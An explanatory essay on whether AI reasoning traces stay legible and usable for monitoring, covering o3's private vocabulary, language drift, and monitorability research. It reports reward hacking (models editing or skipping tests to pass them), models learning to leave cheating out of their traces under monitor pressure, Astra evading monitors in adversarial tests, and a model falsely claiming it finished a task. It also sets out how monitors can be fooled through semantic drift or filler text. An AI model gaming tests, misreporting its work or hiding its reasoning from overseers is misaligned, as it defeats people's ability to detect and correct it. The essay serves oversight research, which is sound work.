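In one test from OpenAI's study of o3's training, the instructions prohibited the model from using code for its calculations. The model generated text about whether anyone would find out if it did, including "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

Adding the only missing words, two instances of "the", gives "They can inspect the vantage of the conversation", which is no clearer. A reader has to replace "vantage" with another word. The model goes on to say that "they" will know because it is running code, so "record" would make sense. But that is a guess from one sentence, and o3's loops of "vantage" and "disclaim" offer too little context to check it.

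In another test, the model wrote, "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". Adding words doesn't connect "makes illusions" to the rest of the sentence, and the sentence is easier to read without it.

Predicativity can't explain either phrase. Vygotsky's other claim, that words take on private senses in inner speech, is a closer match but has less evidence behind it.

### What the reader already knows

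A person who thinks "Hard" doesn't need to name the subject, because they already know what is hard. A model can also leave out the subject, because it can work it out from the question, the files it has opened and everything it has written so far.

However, other readers can see much more of the model's context. Someone with the whole record can find the polynomial function just before "Hard", but nobody can look up what another person had in mind.

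A developer can also run a second copy of the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues suggest that a trace might become illegible to people and current models but stay legible to the model that wrote it. Another copy of that model could then monitor the trace, if developers could rule out collusion between the two copies.

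Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, report that separate reinforcement learning runs developed distinct ways of writing, even when they started from the same model and used the same data. They suggest that a model may therefore be unable to monitor another model trained on the same tasks.

### What a shorter form saves

People who abbreviate their inner speech may save time and effort. Fernyhough and Borghi suggest that condensed inner speech may reduce mental load and that expanded inner speech may help people offload a demanding task, but they leave this for future research.

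A shorter trace saves tokens, but the model doesn't benefit from that unless its training rewards brevity. A person in a hurry can decide to be brief on the spot, while a length penalty changes a model's habits gradually over many responses.

Both people and models may also use fewer words because they are doing more of the thinking without them. Baker and colleagues warn that a length penalty could lead a model to do more of its reasoning in its activations. Hurlburt's participants reported thoughts with no words. A short record may therefore abbreviate the thinking or leave much of it out.

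### Where the style comes from

Children and models both start with language people use to communicate. In Vygotsky's account, a child takes part in conversations and gradually starts using that speech to talk to herself. A model learns to predict text that people have written, and developers then reward it for its answers.

This gives models a source of shorthand that children lack. A model can copy shorthand from people's written notes or the traces of earlier models, while a child can't overhear anyone's inner speech and so has to abbreviate for herself.

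Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and many people have assumed that reinforcement learning teaches them to do this. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested where the habit comes from by counting "wait" in models' answers to a set of maths problems. They classed a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

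| Training | Models that used "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, starting from a model that lacked the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, starting from a model that lacked the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from a model that used the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row still improved at maths by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

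Reinforcement learning can change how a model uses a word it already uses. The developers of OLMo-3 released versions from each stage of its training. The model's use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens during midtraining, and peaked at 17.0 during a later run of reinforcement learning. Before that run, the model wrote things like "Wait, is that correct?" Afterwards, one solution used the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

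Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors to see whether the model would respond with "wait" or a similar word. After reinforcement learning, the model was better at distinguishing errors from correct steps with these words, but it also used them more readily when nothing was wrong.

These results support the idea that models first copy a habit from text and that rewards then strengthen or weaken it. But they cover only "wait", an ordinary word that mostly kept its ordinary purpose, and don't show that o3 learned to use "vantage" the same way. They also link the appearance of "wait" to a stage of training rather than to particular texts.

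### What happens when the task is hard

People are thought to expand their inner speech when a task gets difficult, while some models' reasoning traces seem to become less readable. The evidence for both claims is weak.

Laboratory results in people are mixed, and the experiments don't measure the grammar of spontaneous inner speech. Fernyhough and Borghi mention a study of marathon and half-marathon runners whose self-talk became shorter and more repetitive when the pressure was low. That fits the theory, but research on self-talk in sport often combines silent and spoken words, and the pressure of a race is different from the difficulty of a problem. Self-talk could also become shorter because people use fewer sentences, even if each one is still complete.

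For models, Jose found less legible traces on harder questions, but a faulty server may have affected the result. 1a3orn found that the traces of another model, DeepSeek V3.2, became more clipped as they went on, but comparing early and late parts of a trace doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

Sullivan and Koller found more language drift during reinforcement learning than during supervised fine-tuning when the task was new to the model and required reasoning it wasn't already capable of. This finding is about how a model's language changes during training, so it doesn't show that a trained model writes less clearly whenever it gets stuck.

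A fair comparison would give people and models easier and harder versions of the same problems, and separately measure how much they write or say and how complete their sentences are.

### Plain language for other people

Someone whose condensed thought is just "Kitchen" can still tell a friend, "The charger is in the kitchen." Claude Mythos 5's reasoning likewise tends to return to ordinary prose shortly before it replies to a user. People adjust what they say to what they think the listener knows. Models may do this too, but they have also been trained on what a good reply looks like.

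The adjustment sometimes fails. According to Sullivan and Koller, many users struggle with the unusual style of recent models, and some have built tools to translate "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models, into English. One such tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." A specialist could understand the original, because programmers say that a change "lands" when they merge it into the main version of a program.

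The plain version is also shorter, with four words instead of seven, so brevity can't explain this sentence, even though it sounds clipped. Other users have tried telling models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English designed for technical manuals.

### How much information one token can carry

Tokens are too small to hold much hidden meaning by themselves. If a model chooses from 128,000 possible tokens, the most information that one of them can carry is

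log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Seventeen such questions are enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 128,000, because each answer halves the list of possibilities. A trace of 500 tokens can therefore carry at most about 8,500 bits, roughly one kilobyte, and ordinary English carries much less. A token carries the full 17 bits only if all 128,000 were equally likely. One that a reader could predict with 90% confidence carries log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

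The model's activations can hold far more information than a token can. If a model stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each at every layer for each token, that gives 65,536 bits per layer, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token itself can carry, although the model may not use all of it.

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on activations from earlier positions. When the model in OpenAI's example writes "fudge" after "Hard", it can use what it worked out while reading the tests, and "Hard" doesn't have to encode any of this. So choosing a token can add at most 17 bits to the text, but that limit doesn't apply to what the model can look up when it reads the token.

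Even with attention, a model still has to write things down, because a long calculation has to pass through the text. A human reader can't see the stored activations, but another copy of the model could recalculate them from that text.

### Can one word stand for a whole context?

Because a model can access its earlier activations, a word or two might work like a pointer in programming, which is a small value that gives the location of something larger. For example, a model might spend 300 tokens working out how to convert a date and later write just "date plan", which could be enough for it to use the earlier passage. People do the same when they agree on a long list of arrangements and then call it "Plan B".

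This resembles what Vygotsky called a word's sense. For someone who has read *Dead Souls*, thinking of the title brings much of the book to mind. In both cases, the word is useful because of its context, and someone who lacks that context won't get much from it.

The likeness is limited. A reader can trace "date plan" back to the passage it refers to, but a word like "interview" in inner speech has no such passage, because its sense may come from years of experience and include feelings that the person has never put into words.

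o3's recurring words don't work well as pointers either. "Illusions" appears in traces on unrelated subjects, so it can't always refer back to the same earlier passage. If it has a private sense, the model must have learned that sense during training.

o3's use of "Redwood" is closer to what Vygotsky described, because the word spread well beyond its original reference but kept a common theme. The model used it for nearly anything to do with AI safety. OpenAI found that it sometimes appeared alongside "Mine Safety" or a "PharmaQualityBot", mostly when the model was recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

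None of this shows that o3 used these words to retrieve anything. Attention makes it possible for any word, including "the", to work as a pointer. One test would be to replace "vantage" with "record" and see whether the model's continuation changes more than it does when ordinary synonyms are swapped. Fernyhough and Borghi similarly caution that when an artificial system performs better with something like inner speech, it can be hard to tell whether the speech caused the improvement.

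### Is model shorthand copied from people?

1a3orn argues that most of the shorthand in models' traces imitates human shorthand. The main example is DeepSeek V3.2, which its developers trained with a length penalty. 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its traces went on, the model used fewer forms of "be", left out spaces after punctuation and shortened the animals' names.

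The short names saved hardly any tokens. "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. "Ct" and "Bd" take one token each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird". A longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when 1a3orn spelled out the words.

People save effort by writing "Dg" because they write letter by letter. A model writes in tokens, so imitation explains the short names better than efficiency does. The argument is weaker for the missing forms of "be", because the 89-token version restored the spelling but not the grammar, and leaving out "is" usually saves a token. The length penalty may have encouraged some of the shorthand even if the model first learned it from people.

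1a3orn also doubts that inventing a language is a good way to solve problems. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, hasn't featured in important scientific discoveries. People invent notation, such as the symbols of calculus, but 1a3orn regards this as a small addition to an existing language. English can also be much denser than most traces and still readable, as good essays show.

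A commenter replied that mathematical, logical and programming languages do help people solve problems that aren't about language. The commenter added that people nearly always use language to communicate, which limits how far it can change, while a reasoning trace doesn't have to serve that purpose.

Biddulph accepted the point about shorthand but thought o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" was a different kind of text. It isn't efficient, and Biddulph suspected that the model's language drifted because nothing encouraged it to keep writing like a person. 1a3orn agreed that the argument about imitation doesn't rule out this kind of drift, but thought it was unlikely to become common because developers have reasons to avoid a style less efficient than English.

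### Is a trace like someone's private notes?

Schoen compares o3's early traces to his own hurried notes. He thinks this kind of drift is the most likely way for traces to stop being useful evidence of misbehaviour without a model trying to hide anything. He would like someone to train a model to turn drifted traces back into ordinary language.

Comparing a reasoning trace to notes written for oneself fits closely with Vygotsky's account, since the writer is also the intended reader. The comparison allows for drift in meaning as well as missing words. But people often write notes because they expect to forget things. Someone who finds a note saying "Kitchen. Then zip" in a pocket a month later may have no idea what it means, and will perhaps write more next time. A model rereads its trace with the rest of the context still available, so there is less need for each note to be complete.

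nostalgebraist's view that o3 is an exception also counts against treating private notes as the natural result of training, because it covers these early traces as well.

### What happens to a language without listeners?

In *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, Andresen compares the drift in reasoning traces to the history of English. Most people today can't read King Alfred's 891 translation of Boethius, although every generation in between could understand its parents and its children.

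Andresen identifies two causes of language change. People shorten what they say often, so "going to" becomes "gonna". They also reuse old words for new needs, so the Old English *gesælig*, which meant something like "blessed", became "silly". The need to be understood slows both kinds of change. For example, when English lost most of the word endings that showed who did what to whom, word order became stricter to make up for it. People don't need to understand a reasoning trace, so its language could change much faster.

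Andresen also compares o3's language to Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English that people speak in Gibraltar. One example is "Llévate el brolly que it's raining cats and dogs", which tells someone to take an umbrella. Llanito is a better comparison for language mixing than for o3's vocabulary, because anyone who knows both languages can work the sentence out, and because Llanito has a community of speakers who understand each other.

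A language can drift even when the speaker has a listener. Sullivan and Koller describe earlier experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues in which language models learned to play communication games with each other, and the meanings of words still shifted. Words probably keep their ordinary meanings only if the listener's language isn't changing along with the speaker's.

The history of English also differs from model training in that each generation of speakers learns from the one before, so small changes accumulate. A newly pretrained model learns mostly from human text again, which should undo much of its predecessor's drift unless developers also train it on the predecessor's traces. Andresen thinks the reasoning of OpenAI's models became easier to read after o3, and suggests that the company corrected the problem deliberately.

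Sullivan and Koller offer a mathematical version of the idea that nothing holds a trace's language in place. They define drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes, averaged over questions:

drift = average of Σ P(trace, answer) × ln[P(trace, answer) / M(trace, answer)]

Sullivan and Koller compare the probability that a model gives to a trace and answer with the probability that human language gives to the same text. They prove that when the reward depends only on the answer, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. They don't show that ordinary training is likely to produce such drift. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because its examples give the model a fixed target.

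They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Their definition of drift counts changes in the answer as well as in the trace, so this doesn't show that better reasoning requires stranger language. Suppose human text gives the right answer to a question half the time and one wrong answer the other half. If a model writes the same traces as people but gives the right answer 99% of the time, its drift is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. With the traces still unchanged, drift rises to about 2.76 at 99.9% and keeps growing as the model gets closer to 100%.

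Sullivan and Koller reply that this still counts as language drift. They argue that if a model writes reasoning that usually leads people to a wrong answer, but then gives the right answer, the reasoning must have come to mean something different to the model. But a model could also improve by writing correct reasoning in plain English, and their measure would count that as drift too.

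## What do compressed and drifting traces mean for monitoring?

Monitors can often still use a compressed trace, because a capable reader can fill in much of what is missing. Drift is more dangerous, because a monitor can't tell from a familiar word alone that its meaning has changed. But the worst failure in OpenAI's published experiments came from traces in ordinary English that left out the incriminating part.

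### What a monitor needs from a trace

A monitor can do its job without understanding everything a model writes. If a model is about to delete a date check to make a test pass, the monitor needs to catch the deletion but can ignore the conversions the model tried first. Each departure from plain prose can hide the deletion in a different way.

A compressed trace might read "rm date chk". A monitor with access to the code can identify the check. If the trace reads only "rm it", the monitor has to use earlier parts of the record to identify what "it" refers to. That context is usually available, so compression does the most harm when a developer saves money by giving the monitor only short excerpts.

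Semantic drift is harder to notice than compression. If "tidy" has come to mean "delete", then "I will tidy the date check" sounds harmless, and the monitor has no reason to look for more context.

If the model writes "Voy a borrar la comprobación de la fecha" ("I'm going to delete the date check"), anyone who reads Spanish will know about the deletion. Automated monitors can usually read several languages, so language mixing mostly affects human reviewers.

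Degenerate text can hide the useful words, as in "marinade illusions delete the check marinade marinade". A monitor might dismiss the whole passage as noise, and a developer who filters out gibberish to save money could remove the only mention of deleting the check.

### A weaker model watching a stronger one

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, to monitor a more capable reasoning model while OpenAI was training it on programming tasks. In each task, the model had to make a set of tests pass. It discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the program skip tests. Both left recognisable commands in the code, so the researchers could later find them with a text search and calculate the monitor's recall, the share of cheating it had caught.

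| What GPT-4o saw | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

False alarms were not much more common when GPT-4o read the trace. About 77% of the cases it flagged involved one of these two tricks, compared with 81% without the trace, and some of the rest were probably other kinds of cheating. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, caught only 12% of the tricks even with the trace, partly because it often failed to give a verdict.

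GPT-4o also flagged the clipped passage about the polynomial function ("Many details. Hard."). It detected the plan to "fudge" the result despite the missing words.

Baker and colleagues print two cases that GPT-4o failed to flag. In both, it interpreted the trace correctly and detected the trick, but judged it too leniently. It excused one because the monitored model had also written some working code, and the other because it treated the skipped tests as covering only optional features.

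### When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward

If a monitor can recognise cheating, developers may want to train the model not to do anything the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. To check whether it had cheated, they restored the original tests and ran them again. They gave the monitor, GPT-4o, only the trace.

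When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model learned to edit them and wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught almost all of this cheating.

In another run, the model earned the reward only if the tests passed and GPT-4o did not flag the trace. It produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first model. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that GPT-4o caught fell to near zero.

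One of the resulting traces covers several possible repairs and some functions to double-check. The model then changes a test so that it passes whatever the program does. The trace is easy to read but contains no mention of the change.

A monitor that could also see the edits would probably have caught many of these cases. Baker and colleagues also suspect that complicated cheating is harder to carry out without writing about it. But a model can avoid such a penalty either by behaving better or by leaving the bad behaviour out of its trace. Early in training, the penalty improved the model's behaviour without making it cheat more, but later the model learned to hide its intentions. The researchers could identify this change only because they could detect the cheating independently, which developers often can't do.

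Rewarding readable prose would put milder pressure on a model, because it wouldn't directly penalise the model for admitting that it had deleted a check. But a grader judging clarity might score a neat justification above a muddled but honest account. Training would then make the trace easier to read but less faithful. Baker and colleagues didn't test a reward for readability, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be.

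If developers avoid training a model's reasoning traces directly, to keep them useful for monitoring, they may have to accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model. This drawback is called the "monitorability tax".

### Missing information and illegible wording

Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented hiring decision. A model rates Sally as the better candidate but recommends Tim because Sally is a woman. If it writes this reasoning in French, a monitor that reads only English will miss it, but a translator could recover it. If it writes in English only that Tim has a strong CV, a translator can't recover the real reason because the trace doesn't contain it.

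Giving the trace to another monitor can help tell the two problems apart. If that monitor succeeds, the trace contained the information and the first monitor couldn't read it. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing or in a form that none of them can read. So o3's loops of "vantage" and "disclaim" could contain information even if no existing monitor can find it.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

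In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, define the score as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 80 of 100 honest ones, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

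Guan and colleagues chose this measure because the more common F1 score changes with how often models misbehave. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of honest cases and 99% of dishonest ones scores 0.98 on their measure. Its F1 score is 0.99 if half the cases are dishonest but only about 0.66 if 1% are, even though its accuracy is the same.

The evaluations come in three kinds, including outcome-property and process evaluations. Outcome-property evaluations check whether a monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether a model cheated on an impossible programming task. If the model passed the tests, it must have cheated. Process evaluations use problems that have only a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace. In one trace that failed this check, the model seemed to be using the Chinese remainder theorem, but the text was confusing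 and never named it.

Intervention evaluations change the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time normally, and 85% of the time when the prompt includes a hint that D is right. It would have picked D in some of these cases anyway, and nobody can tell which. But the hint must account for at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

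of the D answers. A monitor gets full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least that share of them. If it does so in only 50%, it gets 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.71.

Strange wording does not by itself lower any of these scores, which should fall only when the wording hides information the monitor needs. If a model writes "illusions marinade" and then states plainly that it will cheat, the monitor can still get a perfect score.

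### What the scores showed

GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor in most of the tests. It did much better with only the trace than with only the monitored model's actions and answers, and generally did best with everything. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability in early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max during reinforcement learning. On average, it rose at first and then stayed fairly steady, although it dropped considerably in the middle of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max run. It mostly rose and fell with trace length. These results suggest that o3's odd vocabulary did not greatly reduce what a monitor could learn, at least for the properties in these tests.

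This is less reassuring because the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, may understand o3's unusual words better than a person would, since GPT-5 models use some of them too. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only OpenAI models as monitors, and that this may have raised the scores of OpenAI's other models.

When monitors read only the reasoning trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score in a comparison with several OpenAI models, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, even though its model family was known at the time for readable traces. Unless the OpenAI monitors were unusually bad at reading Claude's style, its traces must have left out information they needed.

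Monitors also did badly when a model's tools failed and it only had to pretend that it had finished the task. Such a simple lie takes little planning, so the model may not write about it first.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease". Even a monitor that saw both the actions and the trace did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol for most output lengths, so shorter output can't fully explain the decrease.

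According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace, which leaves monitors with less evidence. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, but the company found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with unclear meanings, but was generally understandable. The institute tested legibility only in single exchanges, and has preliminary evidence that Astra may write less legibly later in a long task.

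The institute also measured how well Astra solves competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it can solve half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. If the increase is real, Astra can do much more before it has to write anything down. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the figure too high.

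Astra also has more control over how it words its traces. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models it tested each followed instructions about their traces, such as using only lowercase letters, at most 15.4% of the time. In the institute's test, Astra followed such an instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. The two tests are not directly comparable, and control was much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra uses these abilities to evade monitors.

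OpenAI says that Astra is nevertheless better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on the traces, some of the drop could have come from Astra writing less about what it was doing.

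In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He doesn't mention private vocabulary.

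### Reasoning that leaves no text

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more calculation before it writes each token. An ordinary Transformer runs through its layers once for each token. Recurrent depth sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, as Kahn explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (2026).

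For example, a model that has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times does 100 layers of calculation for each token. The two extra passes through those 20 layers leave no text, so they are a form of latent reasoning. The model can still write a trace in perfect English, but less of its reasoning has to appear there. Such models are attractive because some studies have found that they can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

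Pachocki responded on X that OpenAI cares deeply about trace monitoring. He wrote that the computational depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. He and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on traces to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

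Several other critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to help set an industry standard.

A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would leave Astra far from a model that reasons entirely without text. But outsiders can't check the design, and the time-horizon result gives them reason to ask about it, whether that result comes from the architecture or from the model's general ability. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute had helped write the 2025 position paper on monitorability. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), one of the paper's lead authors, listed latent reasoning as a threat separate from drift away from legible English.

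### Remedies for hard-to-read wording

DeepSeek's language reward reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance, and it doesn't prevent drift. It seems unlikely to encourage concealment, since it depends on the language of the words, not on what they reveal. But if the monitor already reads both languages, a developer gives up some performance for little benefit.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on readable traces before reinforcement learning and leave its reasoning alone afterwards. The research on "wait" suggests that habits from this stage can last. But the method isn't reliable, because o3's loops reportedly became more common after fine-tuning on traces. People also have to check the traces, as they did for R1. If they remove everything that looks bad, the model may learn to leave similar content out of its own reasoning, and Baker and colleagues warn that reinforcement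 learning could then strengthen the habit.

A separate model could paraphrase or translate the trace for a monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this for the version that users see, so that developers don't need to train the original to be presentable. Translating Chinese words is fairly safe, but a model that expands shorthand may add a step that wasn't there, and a fluent translation of "vantage" could hide the translator's uncertainty. The monitor should therefore keep the original too, which means more text to process.

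Outsiders often get only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, and sometimes they don't get a summary at all. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute had planned to use such summaries for monitoring in its cyber evaluations.

A glossary could help when a model consistently uses a word in its own sense, as o3 does with "scoreboard" for whatever is grading it, but not with "overshadow" if that word has no consistent meaning. The institute expects that the right context, such as OpenAI's classification levels for cybersecurity requests, would explain some of Astra's unclear phrases but not others. Compiling a glossary would take a lot of manual reading, and developers would have to recheck it for each new model because meanings change during training.

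### Remedies for missing information

Keeping traces away from graders is meant to prevent the failure in the 2025 experiment, in which the model learned to leave its plans out of its traces. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the traces of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect them from this kind of pressure. The drawback is that users can't read them. Keeping traces from graders also doesn't stop drift, and a strict version of the rule would forbid DeepSeek's language reward.

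The advice not to grade reasoning traces during training is also difficult to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded traces by accident. Even without such mistakes, training on the final answer can affect the trace, because the same model writes both.

Another option is to get the model to write more. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. Running the smaller model this way uses more computing power and may be slower.

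A monitor can also ask the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and read the new trace it writes before replying. In preliminary results, this improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the reply helped less, which suggests that the new traces contained more relevant information than the replies. Developers can use this method only for suspicious cases, which takes less compute than making every trace longer. But a new trace may not accurately describe the earlier reasoning.

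Pachocki also wants to train monitors that can read a model's internal activations. These monitors might detect reasoning that never becomes text, but their findings would be much harder for people to check.

### Is trace monitoring overvalued?

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, wrote in the argument over Astra that readable traces were always too fragile to be the backstop for long-term safety, and that any strategy that depends on them will eventually fail. He thinks trying to preserve them is worthwhile, but doesn't think the field should treat their legibility as a principle.

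Some of the evidence supports him. Monitorability fell between two successive OpenAI models, and traces are a poor guide to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that their monitors were also worse at catching simple tricks that exploit a grader's bias toward certain phrases or formatting.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool that will eventually fail is still worth using while it works, especially if nothing can replace it. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating without the trace and 95% with it. A developer who gave up on traces now would lose that improvement.

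An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internal workings would be at least as good as monitors that read its reasoning traces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that these methods would be strong enough by then. He also said they could overtake trace monitoring because traces had lost nearly all their value, and he didn't find that possibility encouraging.
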